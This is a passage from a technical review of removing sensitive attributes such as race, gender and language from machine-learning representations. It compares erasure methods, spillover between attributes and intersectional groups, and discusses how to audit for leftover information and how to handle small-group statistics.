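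For the other tests with several attributes, the next table shows the largest error or lowest score of any intersectional group, or the gap between such groups.

| Task and measure | No erasure | INLP | LEACE | KINDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days in intensive care: largest error, single run | 5.55 | 10.88 | 5.91 | 7.01 |
| Days in intensive care: largest error, different network, three runs | 8.00 | 8.29 | 8.49 | 8.80 |
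| Outlining parts of the eye: lowest overlap (%), single run | 67.5 | 70.5 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
| Outlining parts of the eye: lowest overlap (%), three runs | 65.9 | 66.5 | 69.2 | 70.2 |
| Smiling in face photographs: gap | 11.5 | 13.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Glaucoma from images and notes: gap | 80.7 | 74.6 | 87.1 | 79.1 |

KINDER's clearest failure was in predicting how long patients stay in intensive care. In the single run, it lowered the average error from 2.59 days to 2.52, and the worst error for any race, gender or age group also fell. But the worst error for any combination of these attributes rose from 5.55 days to 7.01. Three runs with a different network showed the same pattern, so improving the results for each attribute separately doesn't ensure that the worst-off combination benefits.

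Mogharabin and colleagues attribute this to sparse groups, but erasure itself tends to have the same effect. The average stay differed by as much as 5.8 days between groups. If a model predicts the same average stay for the two groups furthest apart, its average errors on them must add up to at least 5.8 days, so at least one is 2.9 days or more. This is the same reasoning as the base-rate argument, applied to days instead of yes-or-no labels.

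The best result was in outlining structures in eye images, where overlap with the correct outline rose both on average and for the worst-off group. But KINDER led LEACE by only one point over three runs, and results varied between runs by about five points. On face photographs, KINDER's intersectional gap was essentially unchanged. INLP did worse there, raising the age gap from 2.7 points to 8.5 and lowering accuracy from 91.1% to 85.7%.

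### Removing the attributes one at a time

Mogharabin and colleagues also repeated the hospital test while erasing one attribute after another. They conclude that repeated erasure often reduces accuracy a lot and makes results for intersectional groups unstable.

| | Accuracy (%) | Intersectional gap | Accuracy of the worst-off group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 92 | 47 | 66 |
| INLP | 78 | 53 | 57 |
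| LEACE | 81 | 73 | 38 |
| KINDER, linear head | 79 | 46 | 50 |
| KINDER, native head | 92 | 44 | 69 |

Erasing the attributes in sequence doesn't explain the loss of accuracy, because the linear heads also scored 78% to 81% when the attributes were erased together. LEACE's intersectional gap was larger in sequence, growing from 54 points to 73. A later LEACE step can't restore an attribute that an earlier one hid from linear classifiers, but the gap may have grown partly because erasing attributes separately leaves their combinations unprotected. However, the gap with no erasure differed by 24 points between the single run and the three-run average, so a 19-point difference in one run is weak evidence against removing attributes in sequence.

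## What happens when the attributes overlap with one another?

Sensitive attributes are often related in the population, and their directions in a representation often overlap too. Because of this overlap, removing two attributes together can reduce accuracy by more or less than the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. It can also widen the gap between groups defined by an attribute that nobody tried to remove.

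### Why the costs don't add up

Suppose a representation consists of three whitened numbers, so each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that for data in this form, subtracting the component along a binary attribute's direction is the smallest edit that hides the attribute from linear classifiers. Let ethnicity lie along $u=(1,0,0)$ and preferred language along $v=(0.8,0.6,0)$, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. If the representation recorded both attributes exactly, their correlation in the population would also be 0.8. For two evenly split binary attributes, a correlation of 0.8 means the two labels match for 90% of people.

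If a task's direction has length 1, erasure reduces the label variance that a linear predictor can explain by a fraction equal to the squared length of the part of that direction in the removed space.

| Task direction | Remove $u$ | Remove $v$ | Sum of the two | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,\,0.6,\,0.8)$ | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| $(1,\,0,\,0)$ | 1 | 0.64 | 1.64 | 1 |

In the first row, the task is unrelated to ethnicity but shares the second coordinate with language. Removing language alone deletes one mixture of the first two coordinates, and a linear classifier can still recover part of the second coordinate from the mixture that remains. Removing both attributes deletes both coordinates entirely. In the second row, the task lies exactly along the ethnicity direction, so removing ethnicity removes all of the task signal, and removing language as well causes no further loss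 of accuracy.

For any two directions of length 1 with cosine $\rho$, let $a$ and $b$ be the task direction's components along them. The joint cost is

$$\frac{a^2+b^2-2\rho ab}{1-\rho^2}.$$

Without overlap, the joint loss in accuracy is $a^2+b^2$, the sum of the separate losses. If $\rho$ is positive, the joint loss exceeds that sum when $\rho(a^2+b^2)>2ab$. This happens when the task is related to one attribute and barely to the other, or when it is related to them in opposite directions. If the task is equally related to both in the same direction, overlap makes the joint loss smaller.

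Joint removal can cause a large loss even when the second attribute adds almost nothing new. If $\rho$ rose to 0.99 in the first row, the loss from removing language alone would be only 0.007, but the loss from removing both would still be 0.36, because erasure deletes a whole direction even if little of the attribute lies along it. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an extreme worked example in which every direction of the representation covaries with the information to be erased, some only slightly, and exact LEACE turns every vector into zero.

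The extra direction is also hard to estimate. When two evenly split attributes have a correlation of 0.99, they differ for only one person in 200, and those few people determine which direction the second erasure deletes.

### Spillover

Spillover is a change in the gap on one attribute caused by removing another. The first row of the table contains an example. Before erasure, the task score is uncorrelated with ethnicity. After language is erased, the best linear score lies along $(-0.288,\,0.384,\,0.8)$, which has a correlation of $-0.31$ with the ethnicity direction. The erasure completely hid language from linear classifiers but created an ethnic gap.

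Incomplete removal also produces spillover in a simpler way, when the model uses a proxy for the removed information. Suppose a representation of a firm's 200 employees records only their gender and whether they care for children. The label is whether a manager rated the employee as ready for promotion.

| Group | People | Rated ready | Accepted using both attributes | Accepted after deleting caring status |
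|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men without children to care for | 80 | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| Men caring for children | 20 | 20% | No | Yes |
| Women without children to care for | 20 | 80% | Yes | No |
| Women caring for children | 80 | 20% | No | No |

When both attributes are available, the most accurate classifier ignores gender and accepts everyone who isn't caring for children. It accepts 80% of the men and 20% of the women and is right 80% of the time. If caring status is removed, the classifier can use only gender. Overall, 68% of men and 32% of women were rated ready, so it now accepts every man and no woman. The gap in acceptance rates by caring status falls from 100 points to 60, the gender gap rises from 60 to 100, and accuracy drops to 68%. Making the representation fully independent of caring status would have prevented this, because gender predicts caring status and would also have had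 to be removed.

Overlap sometimes helps instead. The MovieLens filters described earlier hid gender, age and occupation slightly better than separate encoders did, probably because the three attributes are correlated.

### The debiasing paradox

A correction can also close the gap it targets and still hurt the people who were already worst off. Smirnov, Lemmerich and Strohmaier (2021), in *Quota-based debiasing can decrease representation of the most under-represented groups*, call this the debiasing paradox. Their model has candidates of two colours and two shapes, all with the same distribution of real quality. Selectors misjudge that quality, adding 0.5 standard deviations for green candidates and subtracting 1.5 for stars. Colour and shape are correlated, with stars making up 80% of green candidates and 20% of orange ones.

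Greens look worse than oranges on average, even though being green is an advantage, so a quota on colour seems fair. The next table shows the effect of this quota when a fifth of all candidates are selected.

| Group | Share of candidates | Average perceived quality | Selected without a quota | Selected with a colour quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green circles | 10% | 0.5 | 49.6% | 59.1% |
| Orange circles | 40% | 0 | 30.5% | 24.6% |
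| Green stars | 40% | −1.0 | 6.6% | 10.2% |
| Orange stars | 10% | −1.5 | 2.2% | 1.4% |

The quota helps green circles, who already had the best chances, and cuts the chances of orange stars by about a third. Someone who checked each attribute separately would see only improvement, because the colour gap disappears and the gap between circles and stars narrows from 29 points to 23.

This is a quota on decisions, but editing the candidates' scores could cause the same harm. Adding 0.4 to every green candidate's perceived quality would equalise the two colours' averages, which is close to what the quota does by lowering the bar for greens by 0.42 relative to oranges. Smirnov and colleagues also found cases where a quota lowered the average real quality of the people selected, such as a gender quota at an employer that penalises behaviour associated with women rather than women themselves.

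### FairEnc and its fifteen combinations

In *FairEnc*, Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu (May 2026) ran an unusually complete test of how attributes interact. They removed every combination of race, gender, ethnicity and preferred language from a vision-language model that detects glaucoma, a disease that can cause blindness. The model learns to give an image and its description similar vectors, so it can diagnose an eye by comparing the image with descriptions of diseased and healthy eyes.

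FairEnc works on both the text and the images. A language model rewrites each patient's clinical notes, once without demographic details and five times with random ones, and the text encoder learns to give these versions similar vectors. On the image side, an adversary tries to predict each attribute, and a second penalty estimates mutual information. To make that estimate possible, FairEnc learns 64 reference vectors, describes each image by how close it is to each of them, and compares these descriptions between groups. The image encoder's two removal terms are

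$$\lambda_{\text{MI}}\sum_m I(Z;S_m)\;-\;\lambda_{\text{adv}}\sum_m \mathrm{CE}(\hat s_m,s_m).$$

Both are sums over single attributes, so the target is marginal invariance.

The data are retinal images and notes for 10,000 patients from Harvard-FairVLMed, a public collection. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three random seeds. AUC is multiplied by 100. Each gap is the difference between groups in true positive rate or in false positive rate, whichever is larger, in percentage points.

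| Attributes removed | AUC | Race gap | Gender gap | Ethnicity gap | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model (CLIP) | 68.4 ± 0.9 | 13.0 ± 4.0 | 8.2 ± 2.4 | 6.9 ± 5.4 | 14.0 ± 0.3 |
| Race | 73.3 ± 1.7 | 10.9 ± 2.5 | – | – | – |
| Gender | 69.5 ± 4.5 | – | 6.4 ± 1.9 | – | – |
| Ethnicity | 71.5 ± 5.6 | – | – | 11.4 ± 1.3 | – |
| Language | 70.2 ± 3.8 | – | – | – | 21.2 ± 6.6 |
| Race, gender | 68.6 ± 8.3 | 14.6 ± 10.9 | 9.8 ± 3.1 | – | – |
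| Race, ethnicity | 71.3 ± 4.4 | 11.7 ± 2.7 | – | 12.3 ± 2.7 | – |
| Race, language | 61.9 ± 10.0 | 13.6 ± 11.8 | – | – | 24.7 ± 21.4 |
| Gender, ethnicity | 73.6 ± 1.5 | – | 2.7 ± 2.5 | 10.1 ± 5.0 | – |
| Gender, language | 68.6 ± 6.6 | – | 10.9 ± 1.6 | – | 23.5 ± 6.2 |
| Ethnicity, language | 74.0 ± 3.0 | – | – | 13.8 ± 4.0 | 13.8 ± 4.0 |
| Race, gender, ethnicity | 69.9 ± 7.5 | 13.7 ± 7.9 | 10.9 ± 1.5 | 13.0 ± 7.1 | – |
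| Race, gender, language | 65.3 ± 8.1 | 20.8 ± 10.1 | 9.8 ± 2.4 | – | 14.3 ± 7.3 |
| Race, ethnicity, language | 68.9 ± 3.6 | 9.6 ± 3.4 | – | 11.6 ± 6.3 | 14.2 ± 3.5 |
| Gender, ethnicity, language | 72.1 ± 2.1 | – | 6.1 ± 3.2 | 10.8 ± 5.3 | 21.2 ± 12.8 |
| All four | 74.0 ± 3.0 | 7.0 ± 1.1 | 5.3 ± 2.3 | 11.0 ± 4.1 | 11.6 ± 2.2 |

Removing gender and ethnicity together worked better than removing either alone. Removing race and language together gave the lowest AUC and the widest language gap. Removing all four did about as well as the best pairs on AUC and had the smallest race and language gaps. Elhabebe and colleagues attribute this pattern to base rates in the training data, where glaucoma is about equally common across genders and across ethnic groups, but not across races or language groups. They suggest that this imbalance makes the penalties for race and language interfere with each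 other.

Other rows of the table are inconsistent with the idea that language is hard to combine because it is imbalanced. Ethnicity with language had the highest AUC of any pair. Adding gender to race lowered AUC by almost 5 points, even though gender is balanced. It also raised the difference between races in positive predictions from 2.9 points to 13.9, with a standard deviation of 10.3.

Group size does not explain the pattern either. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) reports that the largest ethnic group makes up 95.8% of this collection and the largest language group 97.3%. It describes race and gender as relatively balanced. By that measure, the best-known good pair and the bad pair each combine a balanced attribute with an unbalanced one.

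Chance may explain much of the pattern. The AUCs for gender with ethnicity and for race with language differ by 11.8 points, about twice the standard error of the difference. With three runs each and such unequal spreads, the difference would have to be about four times the standard error to be statistically significant at the 5% level. When ethnicity and language are removed together, the gaps for the two attributes are identical, and so are their standard deviations, which suggests a copying error.

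Some groups are also very small. According to *Addressing Bias in VLMs for Glaucoma Detection Without Protected Attribute Supervision* (2025), 1.7% of the patients prefer Spanish and 0.8% another language, which would be about 34 and 16 people among the 2,000 in the test set. If half of those 16 have glaucoma, a changed diagnosis for one of those eight moves the group's true positive rate by 12.5 percentage points. A training batch has 32 patients, so on average it contains fewer than one person from the two smaller language groups combined. About 44% of batches would have nobody from either group, and the encoder can't learn anything about hiding language from those batches.

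The comparison also favours the model that removes all four attributes. Elhabebe and colleagues tuned the penalty weights on that model and reused them for every combination, so a model that removes two attributes has only half as many penalty terms. In the four-attribute model, halving the adversary's weight lowered AUC to 68.6 and raised the average gap from 8.7 points to 14.2. Halving the mutual information weight gave an AUC of 70.4 and an average gap of 13.2 points. These changes are about as large as many of the differences between combinations.

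Every model meant to remove a combination of attributes that included ethnicity had a wider ethnicity gap than the ordinary model. Elhabebe and colleagues report each model's gaps only for the attributes it was meant to remove, so the effect on other attributes is unknown. They also did not probe the representations for leakage or measure gaps between intersectional groups.

Elhabebe and colleagues tested whether the image representations could be reused. With all four attributes removed and a new linear classifier trained on the frozen encoder, AUC was 75.6, compared with 73.7 for the ordinary model. The race gap fell from 14.0 points to 6.7, but the gender gap rose from 6.3 to 7.4. On 1,158 images from 656 patients in Egypt, AUC was 71.7, below the ordinary model's 75.1, while the age gap fell from 9.7 points to 6.5. They present age as an attribute that FairEnc had not addressed in training,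 but this is only partly true because the language model that rewrote the notes was instructed to remove or randomise age.

### Spillover from changing a model or its data

Several recent studies measure spillover directly, but two of the main ones change a model's weights or its training data instead of editing a representation. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (February 2026), Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das fine-tuned three language models to prefer unbiased answers to questions about gender, then tested them on multiple-choice questions about nine attributes. Half of the test questions were ambiguous, meaning the text didn't contain the answer and the correct choice was "unknown" or similar.

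Average accuracy rose by 14.5 points for Mistral 7B, 7.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.7 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and it rose on every attribute. But on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, accuracy fell in all three models.

| Physical appearance questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, before tuning | 88.8% | 57.6% | 88.1% |
| Ambiguous, after tuning | 77.8% | 43.3% | 85.7% |
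| Answerable, before tuning | 47.3% | 68.0% | 66.9% |
| Answerable, after tuning | 72.5% | 88.2% | 75.6% |

Llama also lost 5.6 points on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and 4.0 on those about disability. Paraschou and colleagues interpret these declines as growing bias. Another possibility is that the tuned models had become more willing to pick a person, which helps when the text contains the answer and hurts when it doesn't. Accuracy can't separate the two, because it doesn't record whether the wrong answers followed stereotypes. (The Qwen results need extra caution, since one of the p-values is given as 1.611, and a p-value can't exceed 1.)

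Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) ran a test closer to concept erasure in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*. They applied four bias-mitigation methods to ten language models, targeting race, religion, gender or profession. Two of the methods project a single bias direction out of the model's internal vectors. Their main score combines how coherent a model is with how evenly it chooses between stereotypes and their opposites. Across all four methods, this score improved significantly on the targeted attribute in 20.6% of cases and worsened significantly on other attributes in 31.5%.

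Much of that may be damage to the model rather than a transfer of bias, since a loss of coherence lowers the score on every attribute. The projections also reduced stereotyping on the targeted attribute in only 35% of runs when applied to one layer and 42.5% when applied to five. Chand and colleagues computed the bias direction from the final layer but also removed it from earlier layers, where the bias may lie along a different direction.

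Xiao, Xue and colleagues proposed correlation tuning in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (December 2025). The method changes only the sensitive attribute in the training data. It takes some people with good outcomes in the favoured group and records them as members of the other group, until the attribute and the label are uncorrelated. For the 200 employees above, it would change the recorded gender of 36 of the 68 men rated ready, so that half of each recorded gender is rated ready.

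Xiao and colleagues ran the method on five tabular datasets with six kinds of classifier, 20 times each, and measured the gap on an attribute it was not meant to correct. The figures are average relative changes in the difference in favourable predictions.

| Method | Targeted attribute | Other attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Fair-SMOTE (adds synthetic people) | +3.6% | +97.2% |
| FairGenerate (adds synthetic people) | −10.6% | +110.5% |
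| MirrorFair (combines two models' predictions) | −50.9% | −1.5% |
| Correlation tuning, fixed formula | −57.4% | −0.9% |
| Correlation tuning, optimised | −46.9% | −0.4% |

Adding synthetic people changes the relationships among all the columns at once, which would explain the large spillover. But relative changes can exaggerate the spillover, because some of the original gaps were only two or three points. Correlation tuning also reduced the widest intersectional gap in favourable predictions, by 50.3% with the fixed formula and 38.5% with the optimised version.

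Low spillover doesn't guarantee that the targeted gap closes. Among the 200 employees, the relabelling wouldn't change the link between caring status and the label, so the most accurate classifier would still reject everyone who cares for children, and the gender gap would stay at 60 points. Xiao and colleagues designed the optimised version for such cases, and it can overcorrect the targeted attribute to compensate for its proxies.

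### What to measure before choosing which attributes to remove

A table of correlations between the attributes is a natural place to start, but the overlap that matters for erasure is the one between their directions in the whitened representation. From these directions, a designer can calculate the linear cost of every combination without retraining anything. Let $c$ list the task direction's components along the chosen attribute directions, and let $G$ contain the cosines between each pair of them. If none of the directions is redundant, the joint cost is

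$$c^\top G^{-1}c ,$$

which reduces to the earlier formula for two attributes. Four binary attributes have 15 combinations, so the designer can compare all of them in seconds, ideally on people who were not used to estimate the directions. Covering intersectional groups means adding the directions for products of attributes.

It also helps to know the size and base rate of each intersectional group, especially groups that go against the correlation between attributes, such as women without children to care for. These people determine the extra direction that joint erasure deletes, and spillover often harms them. Their numbers also limit what an audit can detect. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) recommends calculating the smallest disparity that could be detected in a group of a given size. With 34 Spanish speakers, an acceptance rate near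 50% has a margin of error of about 17 points either way, so many of the language gaps in the FairEnc table are too small to interpret.

The designer then needs to test each candidate combination by measuring the gaps for every attribute, including those left in the representation, and for the intersectional groups. The designer should tune the penalty weights separately for each combination and run the same tests on an unedited model. Three seeds were too few to rank the combinations in FairEnc, where the standard deviation of AUC across runs of the same combination was as high as 10 points.

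## How can one tell whether all the attributes are gone?

A probe that predicts an attribute proves that the attribute is still in the representation. A probe that fails proves much less. Any classifier that predicts $S$ from $Z$ has an expected cross-entropy of at least $H(S\mid Z)$, so

$$I(Z;S)\;\ge\;H(S)-\mathrm{CE}.$$

The right side is the number of bits the classifier has recovered. If the classifier does no better than guessing, this number is zero, but the representation could still leak any amount of information about the attributes.

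### Why a defeated adversary proves little

The bound is especially weak for an adversary, because an encoder can lower it either by removing information or by making the adversary worse. Suppose an encoder puts women on the left and men on the right, and swaps them whenever the adversary has learned the current arrangement. The adversary never beats guessing for long, but a new classifier trained on the frozen representations would identify everyone's gender.

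In an early test, Elazar and Goldberg (2018, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*) trained encoders on tweets while an adversary tried to predict the author's race (inferred from dialect), gender or age. The data were balanced, so random guessing was right 50% of the time. In one run, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%. A new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the same tweets after the encoder was frozen, reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never processed, accuracy was 59.7%.

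| Task | Attribute | Probe accuracy, no adversary in training (%) | Probe accuracy, after adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention of another user | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention of another user | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention of another user | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

The adversaries all ended near 50% accuracy, but training had removed less than a fifth of the gender information that a probe could detect. Elazar and Goldberg then tried larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries lowered race leakage on the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn the task. No setting worked best in every case, and none removed the attributes completely.

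### What the 2024 re-evaluation found

Cerrato and colleagues ran a similar test on a much larger scale. They trained eight methods on six datasets at eleven penalty strengths, then searched automatically for the classifier that best predicted the sensitive attribute. In total they fitted about 225,000 models and ran the search about 110,000 times.

Four of the methods add randomness to the representation or round it to a few values. With strong penalties, their leakage mostly fell to the level of guessing. The other four produce exact, continuous numbers, and their representations still leaked at many or all penalty strengths. One of these, an adversarial method, made fair decisions on the COMPAS data, but its representations still revealed ethnicity. Another was a software version of the 2013 prototype method. This version outputs continuous values, although the original paper describes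 random assignment.

Cerrato and colleagues explain the difference with a theorem. A one-to-one function, which never gives two different inputs the same output, loses no information. They argue that a network layer $\sigma(Ax+b)$ is one-to-one if its activation $\sigma$ is, as the sigmoid is, so $I(Z;S)=I(X;S)$ at every layer.

The proof needs a further condition, because the weights $A$ can map different inputs to the same output even if the activation doesn't. For example, a layer that gives a column zero weight deletes that column, and LEACE removes whole directions without any randomness. Still, if a dataset has finitely many distinct records, almost any weights will keep them distinct. Training can move the representations of men and women very close together without merging them, and a good enough classifier may still separate them. Noise or rounding makes such close points indistinguishable.

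For *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics* (2021), Reddy, Sharma and colleagues trained about 3,000 models on census records and artificially coloured digits. In many cases, their probes recovered more sensitive information from networks trained with bias mitigation than from ordinary ones, even though the decisions had become fairer. They suspect the methods made decisions fairer mainly by balancing the groups in the loss. Both of these evaluations used one yes-or-no attribute at a time, so neither tested for leakage about combinations of attributes.

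### What a later classifier can reveal

Even when a linear probe cannot recover an attribute from a representation, an ordinary classifier built on that representation can still reveal it. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives an example with points in the plane. Suppose the men form equal clusters in the upper right and lower left quadrants, and the women in the other two. The group means are equal, so a linear probe trained to minimise cross-entropy outputs a constant.

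Suppose someone trains a linear classifier whose four classes happen to match the quadrants. The classifier computes a linear score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. That choice is a nonlinear step, and the predicted class reveals each person's gender. This is the two-coin pattern again, with the signs of the two coordinates as the coins.

A yes-or-no classifier can leak less. If it accepts two equally large gender groups at rates that differ by $g$, guessing gender from its decisions is correct with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac g2$. So if no linear classifier can predict gender with more than 52% accuracy, no yes-or-no linear classifier can have an acceptance gap above 4 percentage points.

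Equal group means don't guarantee that 52% limit. In the four-quadrant example, a line that cuts off the upper right quadrant classifies 75% of people correctly, but training on cross-entropy doesn't find it. If no linear classifier with any cutoff could beat guessing on two equally sized groups, their distributions would have to be identical, but the failure of one trained linear probe is far weaker evidence that they are.

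Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on the occupation biographies after removing gender with RLACE, which searches for a projection on which linear classifiers fail. Linear probes then did at most 2 points better than always guessing the more common gender. Classifiers that distinguished two professions leaked little about gender. But when the researchers trained a classifier to choose labels that would reveal gender, four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all the gender information. An ordinary profession classifier might leak less, since it isn't trained to reveal gender.

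Several yes-or-no classifiers can together act like one classifier with many classes. If a hospital runs a dozen diagnostic classifiers on the same representation, two of them might split patients along the two axes of the example, so that anyone who sees both results for a patient knows that patient's quadrant.

### An audit for several attributes

An audit needs different people for fitting the eraser, training the probes and testing them. In the face photographs that He and colleagues used, a linear probe trained and tested on the eraser's own data after LEACE had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as LEACE guarantees, but linear probes averaged 0.54 to 0.55 on new people, depending on the encoder. All images of the same person have to go into the same part of the data.

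Two controls help in interpreting probe results. The first runs the probes on the unedited representations. If they can't find an attribute there, their failure after erasure doesn't show that it was removed. The second shuffles the sensitive labels and repeats the probe to measure how well it scores by chance. He and colleagues used shuffled labels to set thresholds of 0.523 for the face photographs and 0.578 for their much smaller groups of X-ray patients.

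| Check | Failure it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New linear and nonlinear probes for each attribute | An encoder that only evaded its adversary; nonlinear traces left by a linear eraser | Information about combinations |
| Probe for the intersectional group | The two-coin pattern | Leakage about groups too rare to learn from |
| The same probes among people with the same task label | Leakage that the overall figures conceal | Leakage within the labels of other tasks |
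| Gaps on new people, for every attribute and intersectional group | Unequal errors and spillover | Leakage that the tested classifier doesn't use |

Accuracy is a poor score for the intersectional probe. If 99% of people belong to other groups, a probe that never predicts the rare group is still 99% accurate about who belongs to it. Cross-entropy is better because it gives the number of bits found, which one can compare with the results for the single attributes. With many groups, the probe may also fail because it has too few examples. A less demanding version, based on the chain rule from the second section, gives the probe a person's gender as well as the representation, trains it to predict age, and compares the result with a prediction from gender alone. This version would also detect the two-coin pattern.

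Probes within task labels matter because a release can pass the usual checks and still reveal treatment history among patients with the same diagnosis, as the chest X-rays did after LEACE. Orthogonalisation, which was also tested on those images, subtracts the part of each vector that the sensitive attribute predicts. It raised a neural network's AUC for predicting the chest tube within diagnoses by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with unedited vectors. An auditor should check each label separately, since an average across labels can hide a leak in one of them.

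The auditor should report the strongest probe of each kind, chosen on validation data. In the X-ray study, the validation groups were sometimes too small to identify the strongest probe reliably. For two encoders, the selected probes reached AUCs of 0.67 and 0.65 within diagnoses, while the neural network probe alone reached 0.72 and 0.73.

Even a modest audit involves many tests. Four attributes and their combination make five targets. Two kinds of probe, applied to everyone and within each of two task labels, bring the total to 30 tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the audit will produce 1.5 false alarms on average when no information about the attributes remains, so the thresholds need a correction for multiple testing. Sample size also limits how small a leak the audit can detect. With 1,000 test subjects in two equal groups, a probe's accuracy has a standard error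 of 1.6 points, so the audit could easily miss a leak of 2 points.

The last check is necessary even if every probe fails to predict the attributes, because an output that is independent of group membership can still have different error rates across groups, as in the first section's table of 200 applicants.

### How large a gap chance can produce

Suppose an audit covers 1,600 people in $m$ equal groups, and a classifier accepts each person with probability 0.5. There is no real disparity. Each group has $1600/m$ members, so its observed acceptance rate has a standard error of

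$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{1600/m}}=\frac{\sqrt m}{80}.$$

The observed rates are approximately normal, so the expected gap between the highest and lowest is this standard error times $d_m$, the expected range of $m$ draws from a standard normal distribution. A value $x$ lies within the range unless all the draws are below it or all are above it. Adding up the probability over all values of $x$ gives

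$$d_m=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big[1-\Phi(x)^m-(1-\Phi(x))^m\big]\,dx .$$

| Binary attributes | Groups | People per group | Standard error | $d_m$ | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 800 | 0.018 | 1.13 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 4 | 400 | 0.025 | 2.06 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 16 | 100 | 0.050 | 3.53 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 64 | 25 | 0.100 | 4.69 | 0.47 |

Here, chance alone produces an intersectional gap of 18 points alongside marginal gaps of 2 points, a pattern that looks like gerrymandering. True positive rates are even noisier because they use only people with a positive label. If a tenth of the 1,600 people have one, each of the 16 groups has ten such people, and the expected gap is about 56 points. Uneven group sizes widen the gap further, since the smallest groups produce the most extreme rates.

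Some published results rest on even fewer people. Mogharabin and colleagues report the balanced accuracy of the worst-off intersectional group for 14 models that detect glaucoma in the Harvard-FairVLMed data. This accuracy is exactly 0.0% for six models, 25.0% for one and 50.0% for two, although the models' overall accuracy ranges only from 57% to 74%. Such round numbers suggest that the groups contain only a few people.

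The composition of the data supports this. The smallest combination of diagnosis and group is Hispanic Asian men with glaucoma, and the largest is 2,089 times its size. If the smallest had two members, the largest would contain 44% of the 9,460 patients, which is implausible when about half have glaucoma and 56% are women. The smallest therefore seems to have one member. A model that is right 60% of the time for everyone will misclassify a single patient 40% of the time, and both members of a pair 16% of the time. Applying LEACE to one of the models lowered the worst group's score from 41.9 to 0.0, but a change in the predicted diagnosis of one or two people could explain that.

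### Intervals, pooling and minimum group sizes

A confidence interval shows this uncertainty. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) notes that ignoring estimation error leads both to false alarms and to missed harms, such as small but real disparities in large groups. But common intervals fail in tiny groups. If a classifier rejects all three members of a group, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. The bootstrap, which recomputes a rate on random resamples of the data, also fails because every resample contains only rejected people. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples better, runs from 0% to 56% for the group's acceptance rate.

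*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns each interval into a score called significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the interval's nearer end, or zero if the interval includes zero. Suppose a classifier accepts 64% of one group and 50% of everyone else among 1,600 people. If the group has 100 members, a standard 95% interval for the gap runs from about 4 to 24 points, and the significant excess is 4 points. If it has 25 members, the interval runs from about −5 to 33 points, and the significant excess is zero. The score reduces false alarms, but it treats a gap that could be as large as 33 points the same as no gap, so an auditor who uses it should publish the intervals too.

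Pooling makes estimates for small groups more stable by pulling them towards the overall rate. If $k$ of a group's $n$ members are accepted and the overall acceptance rate is $r$, a pooled estimate is

$$\frac{k+cr}{n+c},$$

where $c$ sets the strength of the pull. The Dirichlet prior that *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) describes for small subgroups works in a similar way. With $r=0.5$ and $c=10$, the estimate for the three rejected people is 38%. That is reasonable if the rejections were bad luck, but it hides the problem if the classifier rejects everyone like them. In a simulation with one sparse group among six, *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) found that Bayesian intervals were generally narrower than bootstrap intervals on small datasets. Some of that precision can come from the prior rather than from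 the group's own data.

Setting a minimum group size avoids unstable estimates by excluding small groups. Estimating a rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence requires about 96 people per group, and estimating it to within 5 points requires about 384. The 16 groups of 100 would meet the first requirement but not the second. However, a minimum size omits people with the rarest combinations of attributes from the audit, and a model can appear to improve when its worst-off group falls below the minimum. The audit should therefore list the excluded groups and their sizes.

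Collecting more data reduces the noise without hiding anyone, but a random sample must be very large to include enough people from rare groups. If a group makes up 0.5% of the population, finding 384 members takes about 77,000 people. Deliberately recruiting more people from rare groups requires a much smaller sample.

### Comparing methods at the same accuracy

Making a classifier less accurate can make it look fairer even when no sensitive information has been removed. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier is right 85% of the time and its acceptance rates differ by 20 points between two groups. Replacing a random half of its decisions with coin flips halves the gap to 10 points and lowers accuracy to 67.5%. A debiasing method with the same gap and accuracy has done no better than the coin flips. At 80% accuracy, coin flips would leave a gap of about 17 points, so a method with a 10-point gap at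 that accuracy improves on them.

If the sensitive attribute and the label are correlated, a weak classifier of the label will also treat the groups more equally. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that this explains how some methods make fair decisions from leaky representations. Measurements of leakage have the same problem, since random noise in a representation hides both the sensitive attributes and the task information.

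The benchmark by Reddy and colleagues has a related weakness. For each measure, they report the best value that any setting of a method achieved on the test data. They did this deliberately to show each method at its best, but the accuracy and fairness listed for a method can come from different models, and there may be no single model that achieves both.

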